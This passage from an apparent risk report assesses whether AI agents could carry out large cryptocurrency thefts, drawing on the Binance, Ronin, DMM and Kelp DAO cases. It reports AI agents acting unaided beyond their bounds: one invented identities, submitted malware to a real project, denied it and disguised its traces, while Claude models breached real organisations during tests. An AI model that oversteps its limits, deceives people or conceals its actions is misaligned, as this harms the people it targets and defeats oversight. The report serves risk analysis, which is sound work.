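An agent can also improve its odds on a weak step by having several ways of doing it. If two independent routes each work 10% of the time and either is enough, the chance of success is 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.1, or 19%. Seven such routes give 52%, even though the agent is no better at any of them. The Binance attackers, for example, tried a fake job after the company caught the tampered download.

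Multiplying the factors simplifies theft in two ways that matter. It treats each step as either a success or a failure, but the Binance thieves lost much of their haul to freezes and still got away with a record sum. It can also count the risk of detection twice, if the chance of getting into a machine already allows for alarms going off and a separate factor covers staying unnoticed. To avoid this, Murray and colleagues left evasion out or set it to 100% in some scenarios. An estimate for a theft can do something similar by counting a step as successful only if nobody noticed in time to stop it, and using the fifth factor only for whatever the other four leave out.

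### How many tries

Binance provides the nearest thing to a real success rate. The company said it had detected and prevented 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026, according to The Block, and one attack got through. Taken at face value, that is one success in 58 tries, or 1.7%. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (57/58)ⁿ, which is about 16% for 10 tries, 50% for 40 and 90% for 133.

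Forty tries, a lot for a team of a dozen people, may not be many for software that can run in many copies. An agent that succeeds once in 58 tries in a test would look like a failure on most benchmarks but be about as good as the attackers who robbed Binance. A low success rate is therefore little reassurance unless something limits the number of tries.

But the figure of 40 is rough. The 57 attacks probably varied a lot. The Block reports that many used fake interviews, malicious developer tools and social engineering, as the successful one did, but some may have been a single email and others the start of a long campaign. Binance did the counting, and it calls the attacks only "suspected" North Korean ones. It may also have counted as a failure the June infection, which its security team caught but which gave the attackers the names they later used in the successful attack.

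The formula also applies only if every try has the same chance of success, but a failure can lower the chance by warning the defender or raise it by teaching the attackers something. If each failure cut the attackers' chance by a twentieth, they would have only about a 29% chance of succeeding, however many times they tried. If each failure raised it by a twentieth, they would reach an even chance after 23 tries instead of 40. Both sides learned something from the June infection, and outsiders can't tell which effect was larger.

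Failures are also nearly invisible in the usual statistics. TRM Labs, which counts thefts and not failed attempts, describes North Korea's best teams as running a small number of precisely targeted operations each year. The Drift and Kelp DAO thefts were only 3% of the hacks it counted up to the end of April 2026. If Binance's figure of 57 is right, there are many failed attempts for each success, unless Binance counted parts of the same attack separately.

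### Whether the thieves used AI

The most common mistake in this field is to treat thieves' use of AI as proof that an AI could do the theft alone. Whether thieves used AI in the 2026 thefts is itself disputed.

Nick Carlsen, an investigator at TRM Labs and former FBI analyst, told Bloomberg he highly suspects that North Korean hackers used AI in both the Drift and Kelp DAO thefts. He cited the thefts' sophistication: "This is all stuff North Korea never used to do." Bloomberg also reports that more than half a dozen researchers described detecting AI as an inexact science, in which investigators judge by an attack's sophistication, its methods and how hard the target must have been to find.

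A leap in skill is weak evidence of AI use, because it could equally come from new recruits, practice or a larger budget. TRM believes a group other than TraderTraitor robbed Drift, so some of what looked new may have been the work of different people. The Drift thieves also sent intermediaries to meet the platform's staff in person, which AI can't explain. In its report on the two thefts, TRM is more careful than Carlsen, writing only that its analysts "have begun to speculate" about AI in the hackers' research and social engineering.

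People tend to drop the caveats as they repeat the story. Constantin (2026) writes in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* that nobody has confirmed the use of AI, which contradicts her headline.

Elliptic, the tracing company that had found the Binance laundering to be "on autopilot", used a better test than how sophisticated the laundering looked. It worked out how an AI agent would behave differently from a simple program, then looked for those differences. CoinTurk reports that when a transaction failed, the launderers' system sent it again unchanged, whereas a capable agent might look at why it failed and try another way. The system also reused the same amounts. Elliptic's co-founder Tom Robinson concluded that there is no evidence so far of an AI agent making the decisions, and that the pattern fits scripts that people wrote and supervised.

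Elliptic's test is more useful than Carlsen's because it could have given the opposite result, but it isn't conclusive. Rodriguez and colleagues report that Gemini 2.0 Flash often got stuck trying minor variations on a failed command, so repetition doesn't rule out a model, at least a poor one. An agent could also write a script and leave it running, and the transactions would look like any other script's. Elliptic left open whether people or some other automated system had chosen the services through which the money moved. And if Chinese launderers had already bought the coins, the pattern reflects their tools, not the thieves'.

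On the break-in, Goncalo Magalhaes of the security firm Immunefi told The National the day after the theft that there was "no sign AI was used here", and Bhaskar Dasgupta of the Middle East Stablecoin Association wouldn't blame AI without evidence. They spoke four days before Binance published its report, when the public knew of only one engineer's laptop, so they had little evidence to judge from. Both thought AI was making attacks easier in general.

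These people disagree less than the headlines suggest. All three could be right, because Carlsen was talking about how thieves planned the April thefts, Elliptic about how somebody moved the October money, and Magalhaes about how the October attackers got in. None of them claimed that an AI had acted without people. Even proof that Carlsen is right would not change any grade, because thieves who ask a model for a list of exchange employees still choose the target, judge the list and decide whom to approach.

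If the thieves used no AI, that isn't evidence that an agent couldn't have done the work. They may have avoided AI out of habit, cost or distrust of the tools.

### Missing defenders and missing safeguards

An agent can look more dangerous in a test than it would be outside if nobody is defending the test network. It never has to recover from a setback like the one the Binance thieves suffered in June. Its success is good evidence that it can find a way through a network but hardly any evidence that it can stay unnoticed, so the result should count towards its grade for getting into machines and be ignored for stealth. Rodriguez and colleagues recommend building defences into the simulations. Murray and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their risk models, which don't account for how defenders might respond to AI, for instance by using AI themselves.

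The other condition is that testers often switch off a model's safeguards, the training and filters that make it refuse harmful requests, to find out the worst it could do. The result measures abilities that the public can't necessarily get from the product. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access, and suggest that a later version could multiply the estimate by the chance of getting it. If that chance were one in two, the illustrative 6.6% would fall to 3.3%. They left the factor out because even the leading models of 2025 could still be jailbroken, meaning tricked into ignoring their safety training.

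The correction works differently for an agent with no human controller. If a model trained to refuse to steal gets onto other machines, it will still refuse unless somebody retrains it, but the developer's filters will no longer be running alongside it. A test with only the filters off is therefore close to an escaped agent's situation, and discounting its result would be a mistake. If the testers have also retrained the model to stop refusing, the test is closer to the situation of a stolen model, because a thief could retrain it the same way and then set it running.

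## Choosing employees and winning their trust

In most of the largest thefts, the thief first found an employee whose computer or login led towards the money, then won enough trust to get that employee to open a file or run a program the thief supplied. The Binance attackers did this by pretending to recruit an engineer. Fake recruiters had already done the same at Ronin in 2022 and DMM Bitcoin in 2024, and the accounts of those thefts show what skills it takes.

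### Two earlier fake jobs

Ronin is a blockchain that the company Sky Mavis built for its game Axie Infinity. On 23 March 2022 thieves took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC from its bridge, which paid out when five of nine verifiers approved. Sky Mavis noticed the theft six days later. According to its post-mortem, *Back to Building* (2022), the attackers compromised one employee, worked their way into the company's systems and gained control of the four verifiers there. The fifth belonged to Axie DAO, a separate group that supports the game. Axie DAO had let Sky Mavis sign transactions on its behalf during a rush of users in November 2021. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission, so the attackers could use Sky Mavis' systems to get the fifth signature too.

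In its post-mortem, Sky Mavis blames spear phishing, meaning deceptive messages written for a particular person, and adds that its staff faced such attacks constantly on social channels. It doesn't mention a job offer. The Block reported the fake job in *How a fake job offer took down the world's most popular crypto game*, citing two anonymous people with direct knowledge of the matter. They said that people posing as staff of a nonexistent company had approached Sky Mavis employees earlier that year, on LinkedIn according to one of them. A senior engineer went through several rounds of interviews, received a very generous offer and opened the offer document, which contained spyware. Sky Mavis declined to comment. The two accounts are consistent, but only the anonymous sources describe the interviews. If the approaches did begin in 2022, the fake recruitment took less than 12 weeks.

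The FBI (2024), the US Defense Department's Cyber Crime Center and Japan's National Police Agency described the DMM Bitcoin theft in a joint statement, which Bloomberg Law's *FBI Says North Korea Actors Stole $308 Million From Crypto's DMM* (2024) quotes. They said that in late March 2024 a North Korean posing as a recruiter on LinkedIn contacted an employee of Ginco, a Japanese company that makes wallet software for businesses, including DMM. The employee had access to Ginco's wallet management system. The recruiter sent the employee a link to malicious code, presented as a pre-employment test.

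In mid-May, The Hacker News (2024) reports from the same statement, the attackers used stolen session data (the information that keeps a user logged in) to impersonate the employee and get into Ginco's internal communications. In late May they probably used that access to alter a genuine payment request from a DMM employee, and 4,502.9 bitcoin went to the thieves. The theft came about two months after the first message. Nobody has published when the employee ran the test, so the recruiter may have needed only a few days of conversation, and the attackers may have spent most of the two months working inside Ginco's systems.

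Both thefts depended on knowing who had useful access. The Ronin attackers needed less precise knowledge. They approached several employees, and the one they compromised didn't have to hold a verifier key, because that person's access led to the rest of the network. The DMM attackers had to know that the exchange relied on another company's software, and which person there could reach the wallet system. They also needed a recruiter and an employer that a professional would believe in, and the patience not to rush anybody. The last skill is answering technical questions. No published account records what the victims asked, but a senior engineer who sits through several interviews will want to know what the company builds, and a coding test has to make sense for the job.

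### Finding the right person

An AI agent can research a named person well. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool built on GPT-4o that searched the web for a volunteer, usually read between two and five sources, and wrote a profile of their interests, work and colleagues. The information was accurate and useful in 88% of cases and wrong for 4% of the participants. But the volunteers had stated their affiliation and field of work when they signed up, which made it easy to find the right person even when the name was common.

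A thief instead starts with a company and has to find an employee's name. No published test measures how well an agent does that. It is probably not much harder than starting with a name when engineers list their employer on a professional network, as the Binance engineer did. Finding the contractor behind an exchange, and the right person at that contractor, looks harder.

The closest thing to a live trial happened by accident in July 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was running agents on two cyber ranges. AISI had given the agents internet access to download tools and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and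 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent decided to solve its exercise by getting malicious code into a public software project. It searched GitHub, a site where developers share code, picked a project and researched the maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. Nobody had told it to do any of this. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026), a blog post that reproduces part of AISI's technical paper, shows that the project had no connection with the exercise, though the agent seems to have believed it did.

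AISI's agent found the people who could accept its code, but at a project that was no use to it. A thief who spends two months courting an employee of the wrong company also ends up with nothing. Research on people is rated "done in tests" because of the profiles. AISI's agent did its research in the real world, but it failed to choose a useful target, which is half of the job.

### Getting a stranger to click

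Researchers have measured how well AI-written phishing works by counting how many recipients click a link. The table compares the 2024 study with an earlier one, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), which used GPT-4 to write its AI emails.

| Kind of email | *Devising and Detecting Phishing* | Heiding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing, as a control | 19–28% | 12% |
| Written by AI | 30–44% | 54% |
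| Designed by people using expert rules | 69–79% | 54% |
| AI with human help | 43–81% | 56% |

The figure for human-designed emails fell by 20 points while the middle of the range for AI rose by 17, so more than half of the change in the gap came from the human-designed emails doing worse. The two studies also sent different emails to different volunteers, so comparing them is weak evidence that AI caught up with human experts in little over a year.

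In their 2024 study, Heiding and colleagues randomly assigned 101 volunteers to the four kinds of email, about 25 to each. A rate of 54% is therefore 13 or 14 people, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 73%. The volunteers came mostly from universities and had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails, so they may have been more likely to click than someone at work. The human experts wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI wrote a different one for each recipient, so the AI matched experts who had put in fairly little effort. A team targeting one engineer at one wallet company would presumably put in more.

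*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) measured ratings instead of clicks. People rated emails that AI wrote using public social media posts as more realistic and less suspicious than real phishing samples from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. The more personal an email was, the less suspicious it seemed (a rank correlation of −0.49, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). But the real samples were mostly easy to beat because they weren't written for a particular reader, and the group that judged the AI emails scored slightly lower on a test of phishing knowledge, 0.51 against 0.58.

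AI can also help defend against phishing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote the AI emails in the 2024 study, flagged 97.25% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. A company could filter its staff's email this way, but the filter would miss messages on LinkedIn, which the fake recruiters used to contact employees at Ginco and, reportedly, Sky Mavis.

### Changing someone's mind

The thieves needed people to keep talking to them and then run something, which takes longer than a click. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a large study of whether AI can persuade people, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted in writing with a person or an AI (they weren't told which) who argued for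 it, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation each and could win up to £1,000. The table gives the average shift in opinion compared with that of people who chatted about something neutral.

| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
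| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters, after coaching with the AI that beat them | 9.7 |
| AI restricted to the debaters' length and speed | about 9.7 |
| AI without restrictions | about 13.9 |

None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was above the AI's average. But without restrictions the AI answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. A recruiter who replied like that would look very odd, so the AI restricted to human length and speed is more relevant for judging a fake recruiter. Under those restrictions the AI lost its lead, which had come from making more factual claims, but it still matched the best debaters the researchers could find and train. Participants also rated the slower version as more human.

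The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after they talked to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7.

Participants' suspicion that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many false claims the partner had made (a correlation of 0.05), and false claims persuaded about as well as true ones. People who rely on the conversation alone are therefore poor at noticing falsehoods. An engineer, however, can look up whether a company exists, which participants in a 14-minute chat had little reason to do.

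The effect had also faded when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human one from 7.3 to 0.4. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This matters little to a thief whose victim runs a program the same day. It could matter to one who spends weeks building trust, though a recruiter who writes every few days may renew the effect each time, which nobody has tested.

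The study shows that models have the conversational skill, but it provides much less evidence about whether they can keep up a false identity with someone who has something to lose. Agreeing with a stranger about policy is quite different from trusting that the stranger is who they claim to be.

### Pressing a real maintainer

AISI's runaway test did involve a false identity and a person who had not agreed to take part. After choosing a project, the Mythos 5 agent opened a GitHub account and proposed a change that contained malware. It then created a second account to pose as an independent reviewer and endorse the change. It wrote to both maintainers as invented people and sent files through an online transfer service to try to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

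The attempt lasted about a day and a half. A member of the public suspected the code, opened it in an isolated environment, and warned publicly that it was malware. The agent denied this. It planned to delay the second account's reply so that it "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated", according to a summary of its reasoning that Willison reproduces from the technical paper. It also edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code.

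On its own, the agent did almost everything in the episode that needed planning. It thought of using a person, invented the characters, opened the accounts and tried to recover when someone caught it. This is stronger evidence of initiative than any of the studies can give, because in those, researchers decided that there would be a deception and whom it would target.

The agent failed this test of skill at deceiving people, though the test may have been unfair. Its accounts were new, and it was asking a favour of people whose job is to check strangers' code and who had nothing to gain, whereas the engineers at Sky Mavis and Ginco believed they might get a job. The agent also got into a technical argument it couldn't win, since anyone could read the code and see that it was lying. A fake recruiter faces easier questions, because outsiders can't inspect a fictitious company.

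AISI cautions that its staff had opened the internet connection and switched off the filters, and that some instructions wrongly led agents to believe the exercise had no legitimate solution, though agents also went out of bounds in runs without that error. AISI can't yet tell when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. If the agent thought it was in a simulation, that matters for judging what it would be willing to do elsewhere, but hardly for judging what it can do. AISI also writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

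Outside experts disagree about calling this "going rogue". In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute objects that the phrase hides the human decisions behind it: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, is more struck by how often agents from several developers choose routes that nobody authorised. Both can be right, and either way the agent acted unaided once people had given it a goal and an internet connection, choosing the target and the deception itself.

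The grade for written contact is "done in tests". Agents have persuaded volunteers to click links, change their opinions and give away money at least as often as skilled people have. Outside tests, an agent has contacted strangers unaided but failed to win them over. One success of that kind would raise the grade, and it would not be surprising after July 2026.

### A week of conversation

An engineer who spends weeks considering a job has many chances to notice something wrong. The best evidence on whether an agent can keep up a deception that long comes from research on romance scams, in which criminals befriend victims over weeks or months and then steer them into fake cryptocurrency investments. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues told volunteers that they would chat with two people on WhatsApp for seven days, for a study of how relationships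 form online. One partner was a person from the university, and the other was an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, with software that paced its replies and kept a record of earlier days.

Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished. On the seventh day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46% of volunteers (ten people) and the human partners with 18% (four people). Volunteers also rated the AI as more trustworthy overall (a difference that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time) and sent it at least 70% of their messages.

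The comparison favors the AI. Its human rivals had six hours of training and were chatting as part of their ordinary work, whereas real scammers have months of practice and often work under threat of violence. The two partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, so some volunteers may have preferred one app to the other. The study gave every volunteer both kinds of partner instead of randomly assigning them to one, which is sensible for so small a sample, but the result still rests on a difference of only six people.

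The agent lasted a week without being exposed, which matters more here than how it compared with humans. It made bad mistakes, such as forgetting a participant's name and introducing itself twice, but the volunteers accepted a casual apology. A few wondered whether it was an AI, usually because it seemed to know so much, but nearly all of them talked themselves out of the idea. Knowing so much would raise less suspicion in someone pretending to run a technology company.

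The models also lied about being AI when instructed to. Gressel and colleagues asked three leading models of the time five versions of the question "are you an AI?", 20 times each, and the models did not admit it in any of the 300 answers. Developers may have since made their models less willing to lie about this.

After the week, the researchers told the volunteers that one partner had been an AI, and 20 of the 22 picked the right one. The researchers put this down to hindsight. It also suggests that the signs were noticeable to anyone who knew to look for them, as many engineers at cryptocurrency companies have been told to do. But the volunteers had an easier task, because they knew that exactly one of their two partners was an AI.

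The study was easier for the agent than a real recruitment in two ways. Volunteers had to talk to each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, so the agent never had to persuade anyone to talk a second time, which is when most strangers stop replying. The researchers had also written the agent's character and its agenda for each day. AISI's agent invented its own characters, but it was a different agent in a different test.

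There is little other evidence on long contact with a target. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) covers 18,648 simulated conversations in which one model tried to scam another. The conversations show that models can reproduce the structure of a scam, but a model playing the victim is a poor substitute for a person.

Scammers had not handed trust-building over to AI agents by 2025. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people from inside scam operations, mostly trafficking survivors who had been forced to chat with victims. All 34 whom they asked about AI, from late 2024 onwards, used ChatGPT every day to translate, polish and draft replies. None described an agent running the whole trust-building stage. The insiders said trafficked workers were still cheaper than the models, so the absence of such agents reflects prices more than ability. They also said managers always gave the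 final stage, where the money changes hands, to their most skilled people.

Long written contact barely qualifies as "done in tests". The evidence is a week of friendly conversation with volunteers who had to keep talking. Nobody has shown an agent taking an engineer from a first message to running a file over about two months, the length of the DMM theft. The tests used models from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models are probably at least as good, so a better test could quickly change this rating.

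### Engineers who know the trick

Fake recruiters have continued to fool cryptocurrency employees since the ruse became public. On the day The Block published its story about Ronin, the security firm ESET described North Korean hackers posing as recruiters to reach staff at aerospace and defence companies. The ruse still worked at Ginco nearly two years later and at Binance in 2026. Engineers who guard billions may be harder to fool than volunteers, because exchanges train their staff, and their wariness may well have stopped many attempts that nobody heard about.

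Part of the reason may be that an engineer who is thinking of leaving has a motive to hide a job offer from their employer, and so can't easily ask the security team whether the recruiter is genuine. Training that works for suspicious invoices works less well for fake job offers. This advantage comes from the ruse itself, so it helps human and AI attackers equally.

It is less clear how far an agent could make up for a low success rate by approaching more people. Heiding and colleagues estimate that AI can make phishing up to 50 times more profitable when the audience is large, because each additional target costs so little. If only one approach in 200 to a trained engineer worked, an agent would need 139 independent approaches for an even chance of at least one success, by the same formula that gave 40 tries at Binance's rate. An agent could keep up that many conversations at once.

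Attempts to trick employees of the same company wouldn't be independent. Romance scammers can drop anyone who doubts them because they have millions of other targets. A thief who wants to rob a particular exchange has perhaps a few hundred engineers to approach, and they talk to each other, so the tenth identical job offer would warn them all. An agent with a goal as loose as "make money" would do better to approach employees at many exchanges and their contractors, and steal from whichever it got into first. It would also need a believable account for each false recruiter. AISI's agent could open accounts on GitHub, but Hackenburg and colleagues point out that platforms control access with identity checks and are likely to tighten them. No test has covered whether an agent can build dozens of professional profiles that survive such checks and a suspicious engineer's search.

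## Breaking into developers' computers and shared software

An engineer who runs a malicious coding test usually gives the attacker access to more than the files on one laptop. Developers build and repair their company's systems, so their computers can reach parts of those systems that most employees never use. A program running on a developer's computer can generally do whatever the developer can do.

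### What a thief gains from one laptop

The most useful thing to steal from a developer's computer is often a session key. When someone signs in with a password and a code from their phone, the server gives their computer this key, a long random string that the computer sends with each later request so the person doesn't have to sign in again. A thief who copies the key can send it too, and the server will treat the thief as the developer without asking for the password or the code. The DMM Bitcoin attackers used stolen session data in this way.

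The computer may also contain credentials for deploying software, which means putting new or changed programs into service. Binance's attackers found a deployment token and used it to start their own program inside the exchange. An employer can limit this access but can't eliminate it, because somebody has to deploy the software. The computer probably contains source code and internal documents too, which show a thief how private systems work.

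### Why thieves go through suppliers

A thief who can't get at an exchange's own developers can target developers at a company the exchange depends on. A company's software supply chain is the outside code, tools and services that its systems rely on. At least three of the nine largest thefts, from Bybit, DMM Bitcoin and Kelp DAO, went through the supply chain, with combined losses of about $2.06 billion. The Bybit theft was traced to a laptop at the company that made its wallet software.

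Customers already allow a supplier's software onto their systems, so their defences treat a malicious change to it as an ordinary update from a trusted source. The supplier may also have less reason to spend on security than the exchanges it serves, because it may hold little money itself, though nobody has measured this. One break-in at a supplier can also give attackers access to many customers.

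Attacking a supplier takes extra research. Thieves have to work out which supplier could help them reach a particular customer's money, and then how to use their access to that supplier to steal it.

### Six weeks inside LayerZero

Kelp DAO issues rsETH, a token that represents ether its customers have deposited. Customers can move rsETH between blockchains over a bridge built on software from LayerZero Labs. When a verifier confirms that a transfer began on the first blockchain, it signs a statement saying so, and a smart contract on the second releases the tokens. The verifier relies on data servers for the contents of the first blockchain's ledger. LayerZero ran some of those servers, and outside companies ran others.

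Kelp DAO's bridge required only one verifier, which LayerZero ran. On 18 April 2026 that verifier signed a statement confirming a transfer that had never happened, and the contract released 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million. The timeline below comes from LayerZero (2026), which published its report a month after the theft with help from the security firms CrowdStrike and Mandiant.

| Date in 2026 | What the attackers did |
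|---|---|
| 6 March | Deceived a LayerZero developer into downloading malicious code |
| 30 March to 16 April | Used the developer's session keys to explore LayerZero's cloud systems and secure their access |
| 16 to 18 April | Moved to the data servers and altered two of them |
| 18 April, 16:30 UTC | Flooded outside data servers with traffic |
| 18 April, 17:35 UTC | Took the rsETH |

The first break-in took less than eight minutes. The developer was on the team that ran the data servers, and the attackers may have chosen their target for that reason or been lucky. The name of the malicious code collection included the word "candidate", which suggests another fake hiring test, though LayerZero says only that somebody deceived the developer. The computer's security software didn't detect the malware. LayerZero required a second proof of identity at every login, but the attackers avoided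 this by using sessions the developer had already opened.

Besides access to the servers, the attackers needed software that gave false answers to the verifier and true ones to LayerZero's monitoring tools, so the people watching saw nothing wrong. The verifier also consulted outside servers, which would have contradicted the false answers. When the flood of traffic knocked those servers offline, the verifier fell back on the two altered ones. The attackers did not steal a private key. As at Binance, they got the system to put a genuine signature on something false.

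The attackers had to understand how the verifier chose its sources and what it did when some of them failed. They could read LayerZero's private code from 30 March, so they had at most 19 days to learn this from the code, build software to exploit it and install that software on a working system. They may have started earlier, using public documents.

CrowdStrike and Mandiant attribute the theft to North Korea with high confidence, but to TraderTraitor with only medium confidence. The report's summary names TraderTraitor without qualification, as do most later accounts.

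### Whose fault the single verifier was

In its *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026), published the day after the theft, LayerZero blamed Kelp DAO for relying on one verifier when LayerZero recommended several. Kelp DAO replied a day later that a single verifier was LayerZero's documented default, and that it had received no specific recommendation to change it through a channel the two teams had kept open since January 2024, according to Unchained's *Kelp DAO Disputes LayerZero's Account of the $290 Million Exploit*. In a longer rebuttal, Kelp DAO accused LayerZero of "blaming users for an issue that was caused by their own infrastructure failure", as quoted in yyctrader's *Kelp DAO Accuses LayerZero of Deflecting Blame for $300M Bridge Hack*.

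LayerZero apologised on 8 May and conceded that it should not have let its verifier act alone for high-value transfers, according to The Block's *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response*. But it still claimed that Kelp DAO had started with two verifiers and then removed one. Kelp DAO replied that LayerZero had approved the change, according to The Defiant's *LayerZero's Incident Report Says Kelp Downgraded From 2-of-2 to 1-of-1 DVN*.

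Two protections had to fail for the theft to succeed. LayerZero's own report covers five layers of protection and lists two as having failed: the number of verifiers, which Kelp DAO chose, and the data servers, which LayerZero ran. A second, independent verifier would not have confirmed the false transfer unless the attackers had deceived it too. One verifier would have been enough that day if the data servers had returned correct data.

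The weakness was common, which matters for judging risk. Unchained's *Kelp DAO Claims LayerZero Approved the Setup It Blamed* cites data showing that about 47% of some 2,665 active applications on LayerZero, or about 1,250, had used a single verifier in the previous 90 days, with an estimated $4.5 billion at risk. Finding Kelp DAO's weakness therefore didn't require inside knowledge, and an agent looking for a bridge with one point of failure would have had many to choose from. The hard part of the attack was breaking into the verifier's data supply.

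### Agents that broke into real companies

In October 2026 Reuters reported that a Chinese-speaking hacker had used AI agents to break into the websites of more than 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere. Snorre Fagerland of the security firm NorForge found the operation because the hacker had left the agents' control panels open to the internet. The panels ran Cairn, an open-source program that coordinates several agents working on one problem. Fagerland had expected agents like these to need at least some supervision but no longer thinks so, according to NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, which carries the Reuters story.

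The hacker did very little beyond choosing to target online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan, outlining preferred methods in fewer than 100 Chinese characters, and starting and paying for the system. The agents looked for weaknesses and tried to exploit them. From 25 September to mid-October they tried to break into more than 1,200 sites, and a successful break-in typically took about 23 hours. The campaign used roughly $5,000 worth of computing, or $50 per success. *ИИ-агенты взломали более 100 сайтов компаний* (2026) gives another of NorForge's estimates, an average of about $5 per task, including failures.

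It isn't clear who chose the individual sites. In the Russian account, the agents selected the shops, but NorForge, quoted in PYMNTS's *Hackers Use AI Agents to Do Hacking for Them* (2026), describes Cairn as a system to which a person gives a target and an objective. If the hacker supplied a list of 1,200 addresses, the agents didn't carry out the whole campaign unaided. The campaign would still be evidence about whether agents can break in, because a person may choose the target when that step is judged alone.

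The agents' ingenuity is the more impressive part of the record. At one large company they found no flaw in the main application, so they searched public records for related systems and found a control panel that looked forgotten. They noticed a subtle weakness in how it handled data and reported that, after hours of trial and error, they had used it to run commands on the server. A patient human intruder works in much the same way. A label in the data suggests that the hacker combined Claude Code, Anthropic's program for running coding agents, with an inexpensive model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. If so, we can't tell from the campaign whether Anthropic's own models would have refused.

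The count of successes may be too high, because it comes largely from what the agents reported to their own panels, and nobody has independently confirmed all of them. Deere said it had taken remedial action and saw no sign that anyone had reached sensitive information. The home appliance maker SharkNinja said the hack had hit a separate site that held only product support information. Reuters couldn't establish how much data the hacker took, if any. According to TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents*, the aim was lasting access to shopping and payment systems that could later be used to steal money, but nobody has reported that he stole any. Fagerland saw only the panels, so he can't rule out that the hacker did some work elsewhere.

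There may also be more of this activity than the panels show. Fagerland found about two dozen that criminals were using, all because their owners had been careless, and this kind of search would miss more careful thieves. Another hacker he watched had tried to get agents to rob a cryptocurrency exchange. This would be the most relevant case on record, but Reuters doesn't say which exchange it was or how far the agents got.

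Other campaigns involved more human work. Cybernews' *Single hacker uses 12 AI agents to launch global cyberattacks* describes one that the security firm Acronis uncovered, in which one person used 12 agents to target hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. The agents had separate jobs and didn't communicate with each other, so the operator carried results from one to the next. Commercial models helped build the system but refused to look for or exploit weaknesses. Their refusals pushed the operator towards weaker models on rented hardware but didn't stop the break-ins.

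### Three break-ins by accident

No criminal was involved in the incidents Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026, which removes the doubt about human help. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models reached the internet from within tests, or while interacting with them, and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The tests were meant to run in closed, fictional environments. Anthropic looked for such cases after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) calls the Hugging Face intrusion perhaps the clearest reported example of a fully autonomous one.

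*Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that three different models were responsible for the breaches, and that they behaved differently once there was evidence that the targets were real. According to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026), two of the three organisations hadn't noticed anything, although the earliest intrusion dated back to April.

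Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six that were affected, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*. That is about one run in 23,500. This rate measures how often a test went wrong in this particular way. It can't be used to calculate how often a model would succeed if it were trying, because almost none of the runs involved an attempt on a real company.

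Breaking in through a weakness exposed to the internet is graded "done in the world". The Anthropic incidents would justify this grade even without the October campaign, because Anthropic has the full record of what its models did and had good reason to wish the incidents hadn't happened.

The grade doesn't cover breaking into an engineer's laptop that has protection software. The Binance and LayerZero attackers got past such software on the computers of people who work with large sums, and nobody has published a case of an agent doing this unaided. When AISI's runaway agent tried to get real people to run its malicious code in July, somebody inspected the code and recognised it as malware. Entry by this route is graded "not shown". Agents' ability to write code is unlikely to be the obstacle, given what the October agents did with a cheap model. Nobody has tested whether an agent can write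 code that professional defences fail to recognise and then get a wary person to run it.

The October campaign can also be used to estimate the cost of repeated attempts. The agents got into about 8% of the sites they tried. If companies in the cryptocurrency supply chain were 100 times harder to break into, about one attempt in 1,200 would succeed. An agent would then need about 830 independent attempts for an even chance of at least one success, which would cost about $4,000 at $5 each. The weakest assumption is that the attempts are independent. Some companies may have no weakness that the agent can find, so repeated attempts on them would not help. There may also be fewer than 830 suppliers worth attacking.

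### From the first machine to the one that matters

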